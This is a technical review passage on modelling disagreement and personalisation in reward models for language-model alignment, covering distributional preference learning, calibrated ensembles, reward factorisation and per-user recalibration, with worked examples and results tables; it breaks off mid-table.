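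Language models used as judges also named a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they agreed. With a standard judging prompt, a judge named a winner for 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on which response was better and 73.8% of the pairs where they were divided.

### A distribution in place of a score

One way to represent disagreement is to give each response a range of values across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning and propose two versions. In the first, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a is preferred to b is

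P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which, like the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If the means are 1 apart, the predicted probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each recorded choice.

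The second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced levels of value. The predicted preference for response A over response B is the chance that a level drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting as one half. This version can represent a response that some people love and others hate, which a bell curve describes poorly.

A model that predicts a distribution over levels can also fit some populations that the mean-and-variance model cannot. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, half of users rank c above both, and the other half rank c below both. The mean-and-variance model predicts a 50% split only when two responses have equal means. Because users split evenly between a and c, and between b and c, all three means must be equal. The model then predicts that 50% of users prefer a to b, but the true figure is 100%. With levels from 1 to 9, the other model could put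 a at 5, b at 4, and c at either 1 or 9 with equal probability, which reproduces all three shares.

The variance represents the effect of whatever the model's input leaves out. Unlike the uncertainty that *RewardUQ* measures, it doesn't disappear as the dataset grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize it for a whole dataset with r², the share of variation in value that comes from differences between responses' means. On the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, r² for the mean-and-variance model was 0.89 when they trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone, and 0.53 on both together. The drop shows that the model detected the mixture even though its input didn't identify which criterion applied to each pair.

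The variance doesn't show why annotators' choices differ. In the same experiment, the extra variance came from two sets of instructions, but a population with two kinds of taste or individual annotators who choose inconsistently could have produced the same result. Comparisons alone also don't fix the scale of the variance, since doubling every mean and standard deviation changes no prediction.

A developer can use the distribution to avoid divisive responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the distribution's 1st percentile instead of its mean, so a response scored well only if its value was unlikely to be very low. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model with levels then preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For the mean-and-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and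 accuracy fell by 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance method to learn from the strength of each vote. They assume that an annotator calls two responses tied if their values differ by less than 0.5, slightly prefers one if the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5, and significantly prefers it if the difference is larger. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the annotators' actual answers. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of A. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 2% of annotators significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 25%. In both cases half of the annotators prefer A at least slightly, so the strength labels provide information about the spread that a count of A's votes does not.

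The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether a model can find divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen undivided pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard models don't produce a disagreement score, so the researchers treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

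| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

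The best distributional model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model's on each dataset. An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, since it means that, given one pair that divided annotators and one that didn't, the model picks the wrong one as divided about a third of the time. Part of the gain also comes from the rule applied to the standard models, which treats a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, and a value below 0.5 means that divided pairs tended to have larger gaps than the others. Treating its large gaps as signs of disagreement would have given 0.600, close to the new method's 0.615. A large gap may mean that two responses are very different, which gives people more to disagree about.

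Zhang and colleagues used the rating model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. For 21 of the 50 prompts with the highest disagreement scores, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied.

### Ensembles that reproduce the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several reward functions. Each one ranks the responses in its own way and carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's prediction for a pair is the total weight of the reward functions that rank the first response higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

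E[ (predicted share − true share)² ] ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. If ten reward functions have equal weight and seven rank A above B, the prediction matches a population in which 70% prefer A.

This standard is stricter than pooled calibration because it compares each prediction with the share for that pair, so errors on different pairs can't cancel out.

A small ensemble can be accurate however many people it represents. To prove this, Halpern and colleagues imagine drawing k people at random and giving each person's reward function equal weight in the ensemble, which makes it an opinion poll of k people. If a share p of the population prefers one response in a pair, the poll's expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since the average error over all possible polls is at most 1/(4k), at least one poll must have an error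 that small. About 1/(4ε) reward functions are therefore enough for a squared error of ε. For example, 25 functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, which typically means being off by 10 percentage points per pair.

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but nobody can observe people's reward functions and sample from them. Finding a perfect ensemble from the shares alone is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even for a single prompt whose shares are known exactly.

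Some sets of shares can't come from any population of people with consistent preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer response a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 210%. This is easy to check with three responses, but the conditions become unmanageable as the number grows. Halpern and colleagues show that a fast way of finding perfect ensembles would also quickly solve the problem of ordering items to violate as few "this before that" requests as possible, which is known to be hard.

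One theorem shows that an ensemble doesn't need members with extreme views, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose the ensemble's typical error is 10 points, and the most representative reward function disagrees with people 20% of the time. At one setting of the theorem, a member counts as extreme only if it disagrees more than 3 × 20% + 40% = 100% of the time. That is impossible, so the guarantee excludes no members at that setting.

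The true share p of people who prefer one response to the other is unknown, and a few votes estimate it only roughly. With n annotators per pair, the measured squared error exceeds the true error by p(1 − p)/n on average. For a pair with a 70% share and four annotators, that is 0.053, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to be off by about 23 percentage points. This added error is the same for every ensemble tested on the same data, so comparisons between them remain valid.

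The researchers build an ensemble by training reward models one at a time. The first learns from soft labels. Each later model trains on the residuals, the differences between the observed shares and the current ensemble's predictions. If 70% of annotators chose response A over B and the first model ranks A higher, the ensemble predicts 100% and the residual is −30 points. That residual pushes the second model to rank B higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two models together would then predict 70%. Because the same weights apply to every pair of responses, the procedure refits them after adding each model, and the next model trains on the remaining errors.

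Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models on four datasets and compared them with the best possible deterministic reward model, which always sides with the majority of annotators. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error than that model on held-out prompts, and the gains tapered off at about six models. The ensemble members also ranked new responses differently from one another.

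### Is the single-model baseline fair?

The deterministic baseline uses only the order of a reward model's scores. If 70% of people prefer A to B and A has the higher score, the baseline predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can score A 0.85 higher than B, which predicts 70% and has no error.

Predicting 50% for every pair sometimes has a lower error than this baseline. If a share s of annotators sides with the majority, the baseline's error is (1 − s)² and the error of predicting 50% is (s − 0.5)². The second minus the first is s − 0.75, so predicting 50% has the lower average error on any dataset whose average majority share is below 75%. The last column below shows the result for the averages that Halpern and colleagues report.

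| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of always predicting 50%, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, while those in the other datasets come from people. On MultiPref in particular, beating the baseline is weak evidence that the ensemble learned how people disagree. A better test, which Halpern and colleagues do not report, would compare the ensemble with one Bradley–Terry model trained on the same soft labels and scored on its probabilities.

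The baseline considers only which response scores higher because a reward model is usually used to train a policy, and a policy trained hard on one reward model gives nearly everyone the higher-scoring response. If the starting policy writes responses A and B equally often, the trained policy's odds of writing A rather than B are e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a gap of 0.85, the trained policy writes A 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. The baseline is therefore reasonable for comparing policies trained with a weak penalty, but it provides little evidence about whether a single reward model can be calibrated.

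An ensemble does have an advantage with three or more responses, because a mixture of rankings can reproduce pairwise shares that no single set of scores fits, such as the two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's paradox. It can still be wrong about which response is most often people's favourite, as in the earlier example of short, medium and long answers. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise shares aren't enough to identify that favourite, and that doing so would take richer data, such as full rankings.

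### Knowing the split without knowing the user

Soft labels, distributions and ensembles all describe how the population divides over a pair of responses. They can predict that 30% of people prefer B, but like any model without information about the user, they can't predict whether the current user is one of them.

Reproducing users' disagreement in a chatbot's answers can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's preferred answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing a policy at random from an ensemble, in proportion to its weight. Suppose 70% of users always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. A system that gives everyone A satisfies 70% of them. One that randomly gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, regardless of who is asking, satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Halpern and colleagues also propose choosing the policy that best fits a user's declared preferences.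 This could satisfy nearly everyone in the example, but the system would first have to learn which users prefer B.

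## Estimating one user's preferences from a few comparisons

A user-conditioned reward model takes in information about the user, usually a few of their earlier choices, so it can give two people different probabilities for the same pair of responses. A few choices are not enough to train a separate model for each user, so developers train most of the model on many people's choices and estimate only a few numbers for each new user. These estimates can be good enough to rank responses correctly but still be wrong about how firm the user's preferences are.

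### Weights over shared reward functions

In reward factorisation, the reward model returns K scores for each response instead of one, and each user has a weight for every score:

r_u(x, a) = w₁ φ₁(x, a) + … + w_K φ_K(x, a)

Here φ₁ to φ_K are reward functions that all users share, and w₁ to w_K are the weights of user u. Suppose one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, and a terse answer scores 4 points higher than a long one on brevity and 2 points lower on detail. For a user with weights 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail, the score gap is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so the user has a 94% chance of preferring the terse answer. With the weights reversed, the gap is −0.8 and the chance is 31%. In practice, the functions are learned during training and may not correspond to anything a person would name.

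Training fits the functions and the weights together, using choices labelled with each person's anonymous ID. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and fits only the K weights to that user's choices.

Three papers proposed this design at about the same time, with different restrictions on the weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires weights that are never negative and add up to 1. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which allows any weights but penalises large ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) also allows any weights.

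Requiring each user's weights to add up to 1 limits which users the model can represent. Without this restriction, doubling all of a user's weights doubles every score gap, so the model can represent two users who have the same tastes but differ in how strongly they hold them. With the restriction, a user's score gap for any pair is a weighted average of the shared functions' gaps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If all K functions rank A above B, the model also predicts that every user prefers A.

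Barreto and colleagues tested how well a model can predict a user's choices from a few earlier ones, using simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten choices from each of 500 new users, their model predicted about 70% of further choices correctly. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model on the same ten choices did not improve its predictions, so the features that pooled training learns apparently don't capture how users differ. Shenfeld and colleagues found that five choices from a new user were enough for their model to beat a shared model when language models played the users. In a test with real people, participants preferred answers adapted to them over GPT-4o's default answers in 67% of comparisons.

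### Latent variables and prototypes

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a latent variable, a short list of unobserved numbers. Its method, VPL, uses a neural network called an encoder to turn the user's earlier choices into a normal distribution over this variable. The reward model takes the prompt, the response and a value drawn from this distribution. Training improves the prediction of the user's other choices but penalises the encoder for moving the user's distribution away from a fixed prior, the distribution assumed for a user about whom nothing is known.

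One test simulated two users, one who preferred the more helpful response and one who preferred the more honest one. On pairs where the two disagreed, VPL ranked 74.8% correctly, compared with 49.8% for a shared model. A shared model can't do much better than 50% on such pairs, so the test shows that VPL can tell two opposed users apart, but it shows little about users who mostly agree.

The penalty can also make the encoder ignore the user's choices. If those choices improve predictions only slightly, training can reach a low loss by giving every user the prior. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this failure, called posterior collapse, in VPL. Replacing a user's latent variable with random noise hardly changed VPL's predictions, and the encoder's outputs drifted to the prior's mean and variance during training. A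 collapsed model is in effect a pooled model and makes the same errors for individual users.

*PAL* (2024) represents each user as a point in a preference space, computed as a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. A response scores higher the closer it lies to the user's point. Ryan and colleagues implemented a version that instead scores a response by its dot product with the user's point. Each prototype then acts as a shared reward function, so the method becomes a form of reward factorisation.

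*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to borrow directly from similar users. A language model reads a user's history, writes a description of the user's preferences and a scoring rubric, and uses the rubric to score responses. The system also groups users by these descriptions. The final score is the sum of two averages, one from several scorings for the user and one from scorings based on the most similar users. This step raised accuracy by about 3%. The two averages have equal weight however many choices the user has supplied, though a user with a long history should need less information from similar users.

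### Why a single best estimate is overconfident

Suppose a user chooses between a short and a long answer three times and picks the short one each time. The best-fitting estimate is that the user picks short answers 100% of the time. But a user who picks them 80% of the time would also pick three in a row about half the time, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. A better prediction averages the predictions for all the users who could have made these choices, giving more weight to those who would have made them more often.

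The table assumes that users' true probabilities of picking the short answer are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Among users who picked it s times out of k, the average true probability is then (s + 1)/(k + 2).

| Choices so far | Short answer picked | Best-fitting probability | Average over plausible users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 92% |

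The averages are calibrated in this population. Among users who picked the short answer in all three comparisons, 80% pick it the next time. The best-fitting estimate for these users is 100%, which is 20 points too high.

The averages lie closer to 50% because 50% is this population's mean. Among the firm users, who choose A 95% of the time, and the mild users, who choose it 55% of the time, the mean is 75%, and the estimate for a user who has chosen A three times in a row should be 88%. This pull towards the population's mean is called shrinkage.

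PReF's penalty on large weights also shrinks predictions, but the developer sets the amount. For example, suppose a model has one weight and a user has made three choices, each time picking the response that scores 1 higher on the shared function. With a penalty strength of 1, the model predicts a 71% chance that the user will pick the higher-scoring response in a fourth such pair. With a strength of 0.1, it predicts 92%. Either could be right, depending on how much users vary. LoRe has no such penalty, so if one shared function favours the chosen response most strongly in all three pairs, LoRe puts all of the user's weight on that function.

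Uncertainty about a user's preferences should lower a reward model's confidence, even if the estimated score gap between two responses is correct on average. Suppose a user's true gap is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The logistic function converts the average gap of 2 to an 88% chance that the user chooses the first response. But a gap of 0 gives a 50% chance and a gap of 4 gives 98%, so the user's actual chance of choosing it is 74%. This is below 88% because the logistic function flattens as the gap grows.

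PReF calculates a range of plausible weights for each user and uses it to choose the next question, but it bases its predictions on the single best estimate.

### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization, builds uncertainty into the prediction by representing the user and the shared preference styles as normal distributions in a common 64-dimensional space.

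An encoder first turns each of the user's earlier choices into a normal distribution, with a centre and a variance in each dimension. The method then multiplies these distributions together to get one for the user, which gives more weight to choices with a small variance. In one dimension, if one choice has its centre at 0 and a variance of 1, and another has its centre at 4 and a variance of 1/3, the user's distribution has its centre at 3 and a variance of 1/4. The user's variance depends only on the variances of the choices, so it falls with every additional choice, even if the choices disagree. In this example, it would also be 1/4 if both choices had their centres at 3.

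The next step compares the user with K shared bases, where K was 8 or 12 in the main experiments. Each base is a normal distribution with its own reward function, and its squared distance from the user is

d_k² = ( |μ_u − μ_k|² + |s_u − s_k|² ) / D

μ_u and s_u are the centre and standard deviations of the user's distribution, μ_k and s_k are those of base k, and D is the number of dimensions. The user's weight on base k is proportional to e^(−d_k²/τ), where τ is a tuned constant, so the nearest bases get the most weight. The weights sum to 1.

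For a new pair of responses, each base's reward function gives its own score gap Δ_k. The method calculates the weighted mean m and variance v of these gaps:

m = Σ w_k Δ_k, v = Σ w_k (Δ_k − m)²

P(a preferred to b) = σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

The last formula approximates the average of the logistic function over a normal distribution of gaps. Suppose the user is equally far from two bases, one with a gap of 4 and the other with a gap of 0. The weights are 0.5 each, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. Dividing 2 by √(1 + π/2) = 1.60 gives 1.25, which lowers the prediction from 88% to 78%. This is higher than the 74% calculated earlier because the formula assumes a normal distribution of gaps, not two separate values. Training uses the same reduced probability in its loss, so pairs with a large variance change the model less.

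The reduction never changes which response has the higher probability. It depends on v, the spread of the bases' gaps under the user's weights, so it doesn't reflect only a lack of data. A user with a thousand choices whose preferences really are halfway between the two styles has the same variance of 4, and gets an estimate of 78% even if the true probability is 88%. A user whose single choice happens to put almost all the weight on the first base has almost no variance, and gets 98%.

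The user's distribution is wider when there are few choices, but this may not affect the prediction. If all bases have the same standard deviations, a wider user distribution adds the same amount to every distance and leaves the weights unchanged. Training may compensate, since it favours encoders that predict well from small sets of choices, but the formula does not guarantee more cautious predictions for users with less data.

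### Accuracy and calibration together

Lee and colleagues compared the method with a shared Bradley–Terry model on three datasets. PRISM supplied 1,246 real participants, and those not used in training contributed about ten choices each. TL;DR contains 40 annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The users in PersonalLLM are simulated. The results combine users from the training data with new users.

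| Dataset | Accuracy, shared | Accuracy, VRF | Log loss, shared | Log loss, VRF | Brier score, shared | Brier score, VRF | ECE, shared | ECE, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% | 0.686 | 0.635 | 0.240 | 0.224 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per training user | 60.9% | 62.9% | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.4% | 95.3% | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

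On PRISM, ECE fell by two thirds while accuracy rose by less than 2 points. On TL;DR, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 pairs per user. With 150 pairs, accuracy rose by 2 points but ECE did not improve, and both models had a higher log loss than the 0.69 they would get by predicting 50% for every pair. The researchers take this as evidence that the method helps most when data are scarce, but ECE varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so the two TL;DR results support that only weakly.

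The attenuated loss seems to improve ranking as well. Replacing it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared model's accuracy.

The fall in ECE does not show that predictions became well calibrated for individual users. The researchers calculated ECE over all users together, so different users' errors can cancel, and about nine test pairs per PRISM participant are too few to check each participant's calibration. The shared model was the only baseline for calibration. Variational Reward Factorization both personalises score gaps and shrinks them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A shared model with smaller gaps might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE.

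PersonalLLM is an especially favourable test for reward factorisation because each simulated user is a set of weights over ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes. Each user always prefers the response with the higher weighted score. All users are therefore equally consistent, so the dataset can't test whether a model learns how consistent each person's preferences are.

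Even so, four other personalised methods ranked responses less accurately on it than the shared model did. The table shows accuracy for the most diverse users, for whom personalisation should help most.

| Method | Users in the training data | New users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
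| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.6% | 95.1% | 95.3% |

PReF did well for users with 45 choices in the training data and badly for new users with nine, which suggests that it overfitted those nine choices. The shared model's 90% accuracy also means that these users agreed about most pairs, even in the most diverse setting, because each pair consisted of a user's best and worst of eight responses. Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree completely, a model that distinguishes between them cannot reach a lower loss than one that doesn't, and will generally need more data to match it. On PRISM, PAL was slightly more accurate than the shared model, LoRe about equal and VPL slightly worse.

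### Intervals around a user's weights

Another method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, keeps every plausible set of weights and reports how uncertain each weight is (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Missing Coefficients*). It starts with a library of language models, each fine-tuned to do well on one reward, such as coherence or vivid imagery in a story. It then averages the models' parameters into one personalised model, using the user's weights to set how much each model contributes.

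The weights come from the user's choices. Before any choices, the prior treats all rewards as equally important on average. The probability of a choice is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ( w · d / τ )

Here d lists the differences between the two outputs on each reward, scaled so that the largest difference is 1 or −1, and w · d is their weighted sum. This scaling removes the overall size of the differences, so the formula can't predict that a user will be less decided about two nearly identical outputs. The temperature τ describes how firmly or consistently the user chooses, separately from what the user likes. Sampling from the posterior, the distribution of weights and temperatures given the user's choices, gives an average and an interval for each weight.

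In simulations, the researchers checked how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true value of a weight divided by the temperature.

| Source of the interval | After 10 choices | After 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| The prior alone, ignoring the choices | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| Best-fitting estimates from resampled choices | 53.1% | 61.6% |

The low coverage in the last row again shows that best-fitting estimates are overconfident. The coverage in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated users came from the method's own prior and formula, and under those conditions correct Bayesian intervals cover the true value 90% of the time by design. The prior's intervals did equally well without using any choices, and were slightly narrower on average. There are 16 to 29 weights to estimate, and a choice between two outputs gives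 no direct information about rewards on which they score the same. In further simulations with up to 100 choices, the intervals for the weights were still 92–100% as wide as the prior's.

The intervals also depend on the prior being right. When Shen and colleagues fitted a prior that assumed users were more alike than they were, coverage fell to between 71% and 77%. Randomly reversing 15% of the choices reduced coverage much less.

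### Better questions and better starting points

Choosing questions well helps when a system can ask only a few. PReF asks about the pair of responses for which the predicted preference varies most across the plausible weights. VPL picks questions whose answers should reveal the most about the latent variable, and in simulated robot tasks this halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance.

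*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system, CAPE, that predicts preferences it never asked about. CAPE asks users directly about criteria such as the level of detail or the use of analogies, instead of showing them pairs of responses. It first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, someone who wants detailed explanations is also more likely to want worked examples. For a new user, CAPE starts from the population's distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer, and next asks about the criterion expected to reduce uncertainty most.

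With five questions, CAPE's responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, while choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per user. CAPE keeps a probability for every possible preference, which a calibration check would need, but alignment scores don't show whether those probabilities were right.

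All this requires data from earlier users. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) replaces such data with a language model's guess about a new user's trade-offs, such as how much money an hour saved is worth. The system converts the guess into a prior and updates it with the user's choices. On seven datasets, accuracy before the user had made any choices was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than with an uninformed prior. A guess with too little uncertainty would produce the same kind of overconfidence as a prior that understates how much users differ.

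### Users unlike the population

Shrinkage makes predictions better on average but worse for users who differ from the population. In the earlier example, the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority chooses it 10% of the time. Suppose a minority user picks B on the first few questions of this kind. The table shows the predicted chance that this user will pick A next, if the system knows both groups and their sizes and averages over them correctly.

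| Choices so far, all for B | Minority is 30% of users | Minority is 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 88% |
| 1 | 26% | 78% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% |

The minority user's true probability of choosing A is 10% throughout. With the larger minority, one choice of B is enough for the system to rank B above A. With the smaller minority, the system still predicts a 78% chance of A after that choice. This prediction is calibrated across all users with the same history, since most people who pick B once are majority users making an unusual choice. It is 68 points too high for the minority user, whom the system can't yet distinguish from them.

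Experiments with Bayesian Pairwise Merging show both sides of this trade-off. After 100 choices per user, simulated users compared outputs from models merged with the shrunken weights and with the best-fitting weights. The shrunken weights won only 28% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 45% for image captions and 43% for stories. Estimates that give overconfident probabilities can therefore still produce outputs that users prefer, because those estimates are further from the average. With 25 choices, however, giving every reward equal weight predicted held-out choices best on the caption and story tasks.

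More choices from a user eventually outweigh a prior that makes their tastes seem unlikely, but they don't help if the shared functions can't express those tastes. If no combination of the functions favours B, the model will never predict that the user prefers B, however often they choose it. Recruiting more varied annotators is a better remedy in that case. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound stays above zero however many choices each one makes. With a fixed total number of choices, it is lowest when each choice comes from a different annotator. But with only one choice per annotator, a model couldn't learn how one person's preferences relate to each other, so a dataset for personalisation needs many annotators with at least several choices each.

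## Rescaling scores and fixing their zero and unit

A recalibration map is a function that turns a reward model's score gaps into better calibrated probabilities. Developers fit it after training, using choices left out of the training data, without changing the reward model. A single map can correct errors that all users share, such as general overconfidence, but errors that differ between users require a separate map for each user or a model that estimates how firmly each user chooses.

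### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every score gap by the same positive number T, called the temperature:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( gap / T )

A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out choices.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in P = σ(a × gap + b). For preference pairs, b should normally be zero. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap and should change the probability from P to 1 − P, which happens for every gap only if b is zero. With b = 0, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. A nonzero b makes sense only if people tend to favour, say, whichever response appears first on the screen.

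Isotonic regression sorts the held-out pairs by the size of the score gap. Without assuming a formula, it then finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the gap grows. Suppose people chose the higher-scored response in 60% of pairs with small gaps, 70% with medium gaps and 64% with large gaps, and each group has the same number of pairs. Isotonic regression averages the two groups that are out of order and predicts 60%, 67% and 67%.

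The 100 pairs used earlier to illustrate ECE show how the methods differ. In the temperature column, all pairs in a row have the average gap.

| Original prediction | Observed share | After temperature scaling, T = 2.0 | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| 75% | 65% | 63% | 65% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

The temperature lowers the ECE from 0.07 to about 0.02. Isotonic regression lowers it to zero on these pairs, but partly by fitting chance variation, since the last row contains only 20 choices. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth maps did better than maps that sort predictions into bins. It judged methods by how much they improved measures such as the Brier score, because a map can reduce calibration error while erasing useful distinctions between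 cases. The experiments covered tabular data and images, not reward models.

A shared temperature is well suited to correcting the inflation that majority voting causes. With five annotators per pair, majority labels turn true shares of 55%, 70% and 90% into predictions of 59%, 84% and 99.1%. Undoing this exactly would take temperatures between 1.9 and 2.2, so a single temperature of about 2 nearly restores all three shares. Both detecting the inflation and finding the right temperature require individual votes.

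### What a shared map cannot repair

A map shared by all users receives only the score gap, so it gives the same probability to users with the same gap. The pooled model's gap is 1.10 for both the firm users, who choose A 95% of the time, and the mild users, who choose it 55% of the time. Firm users need a temperature of 0.37, which raises the gap to 2.94, and mild users need 5.5, which lowers it to 0.20. The best shared temperature is T = 1, which leaves the prediction at 75% for both groups. Isotonic regression would leave it there too.

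Giving each user a temperature fixes this because these users differ only in the strength of their preferences, but it doesn't help when users rank responses differently. In the earlier example, where the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority 10%, the pooled prediction is 66% and the score gap is 0.66. A temperature of 0.30 is right for the majority. The minority would need −0.30, because a positive temperature can bring the prediction no lower than 50%. Allowing negative temperatures would reverse a minority user's order on every pair, including those where that user agrees with everyone else.

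A per-user temperature can make a user's predictions calibrated even though the predicted probability is wrong for every pair. Suppose a user picks the response they prefer 90% of the time, but their preferences agree with the pooled ranking on only 70% of pairs. This user then chooses the higher-scored response in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. If all the score gaps are the same size, the fitted temperature gives 66% for every pair. That prediction is calibrated for this user, but it is 24 points too low on pairs where the user agrees with the ranking and 56 points too high on pairs where the user disagrees.

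### Fitting a temperature from a few choices

Ten choices are often too few to estimate a user's temperature, even though it is a single number. Suppose a user compares ten pairs, each with a score gap of 1.10. A firm user has a 60% chance of picking the higher-scored response all ten times. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which predicts that the user will always pick the higher-scored response. A mild user has about a 50% chance of picking it five times or fewer, in which case no finite positive temperature fits best.

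The remedy is again shrinkage, this time towards temperatures common in the population. The table shows the result for a population that is half firm and half mild.

| Higher-scored response picked, out of 10 | Best-fitting temperature | Its prediction | Prediction using the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 90% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 80% | 75% |
| 7 | 1.30 | 70% | 57% |
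| 5 | infinite | 50% | 55% |

At eight out of ten, the two types are almost equally likely, and the prediction returns to the pooled 75%. A real population would have a continuous range of temperatures, so the predictions would change more gradually.

Raj's study of PRISM participants, described earlier, is the closest test on people who use language models. Each participant's slope plays a similar role to an inverse temperature, but Raj fitted the slopes to ratings, not to choices between responses.

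### Separate maps for each user in recommender systems

Recommender systems offer more direct evidence. A recommender scores each item, such as a film or a book, for each user and shows the items with the highest scores. These scores rank items well but aren't probabilities. *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (2024) introduces PerK, which fits Platt scaling separately for each user to predict the probability that the user will interact with an item. Here b is useful because each score belongs to a single item instead of a pair, and users differ in how many items they like.

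The researchers compared this with one shared Platt map on four datasets, using the same recommender. The table shows the ECE.

| Dataset | No recalibration | One shared map | One map per user |
|---|---|---|---|
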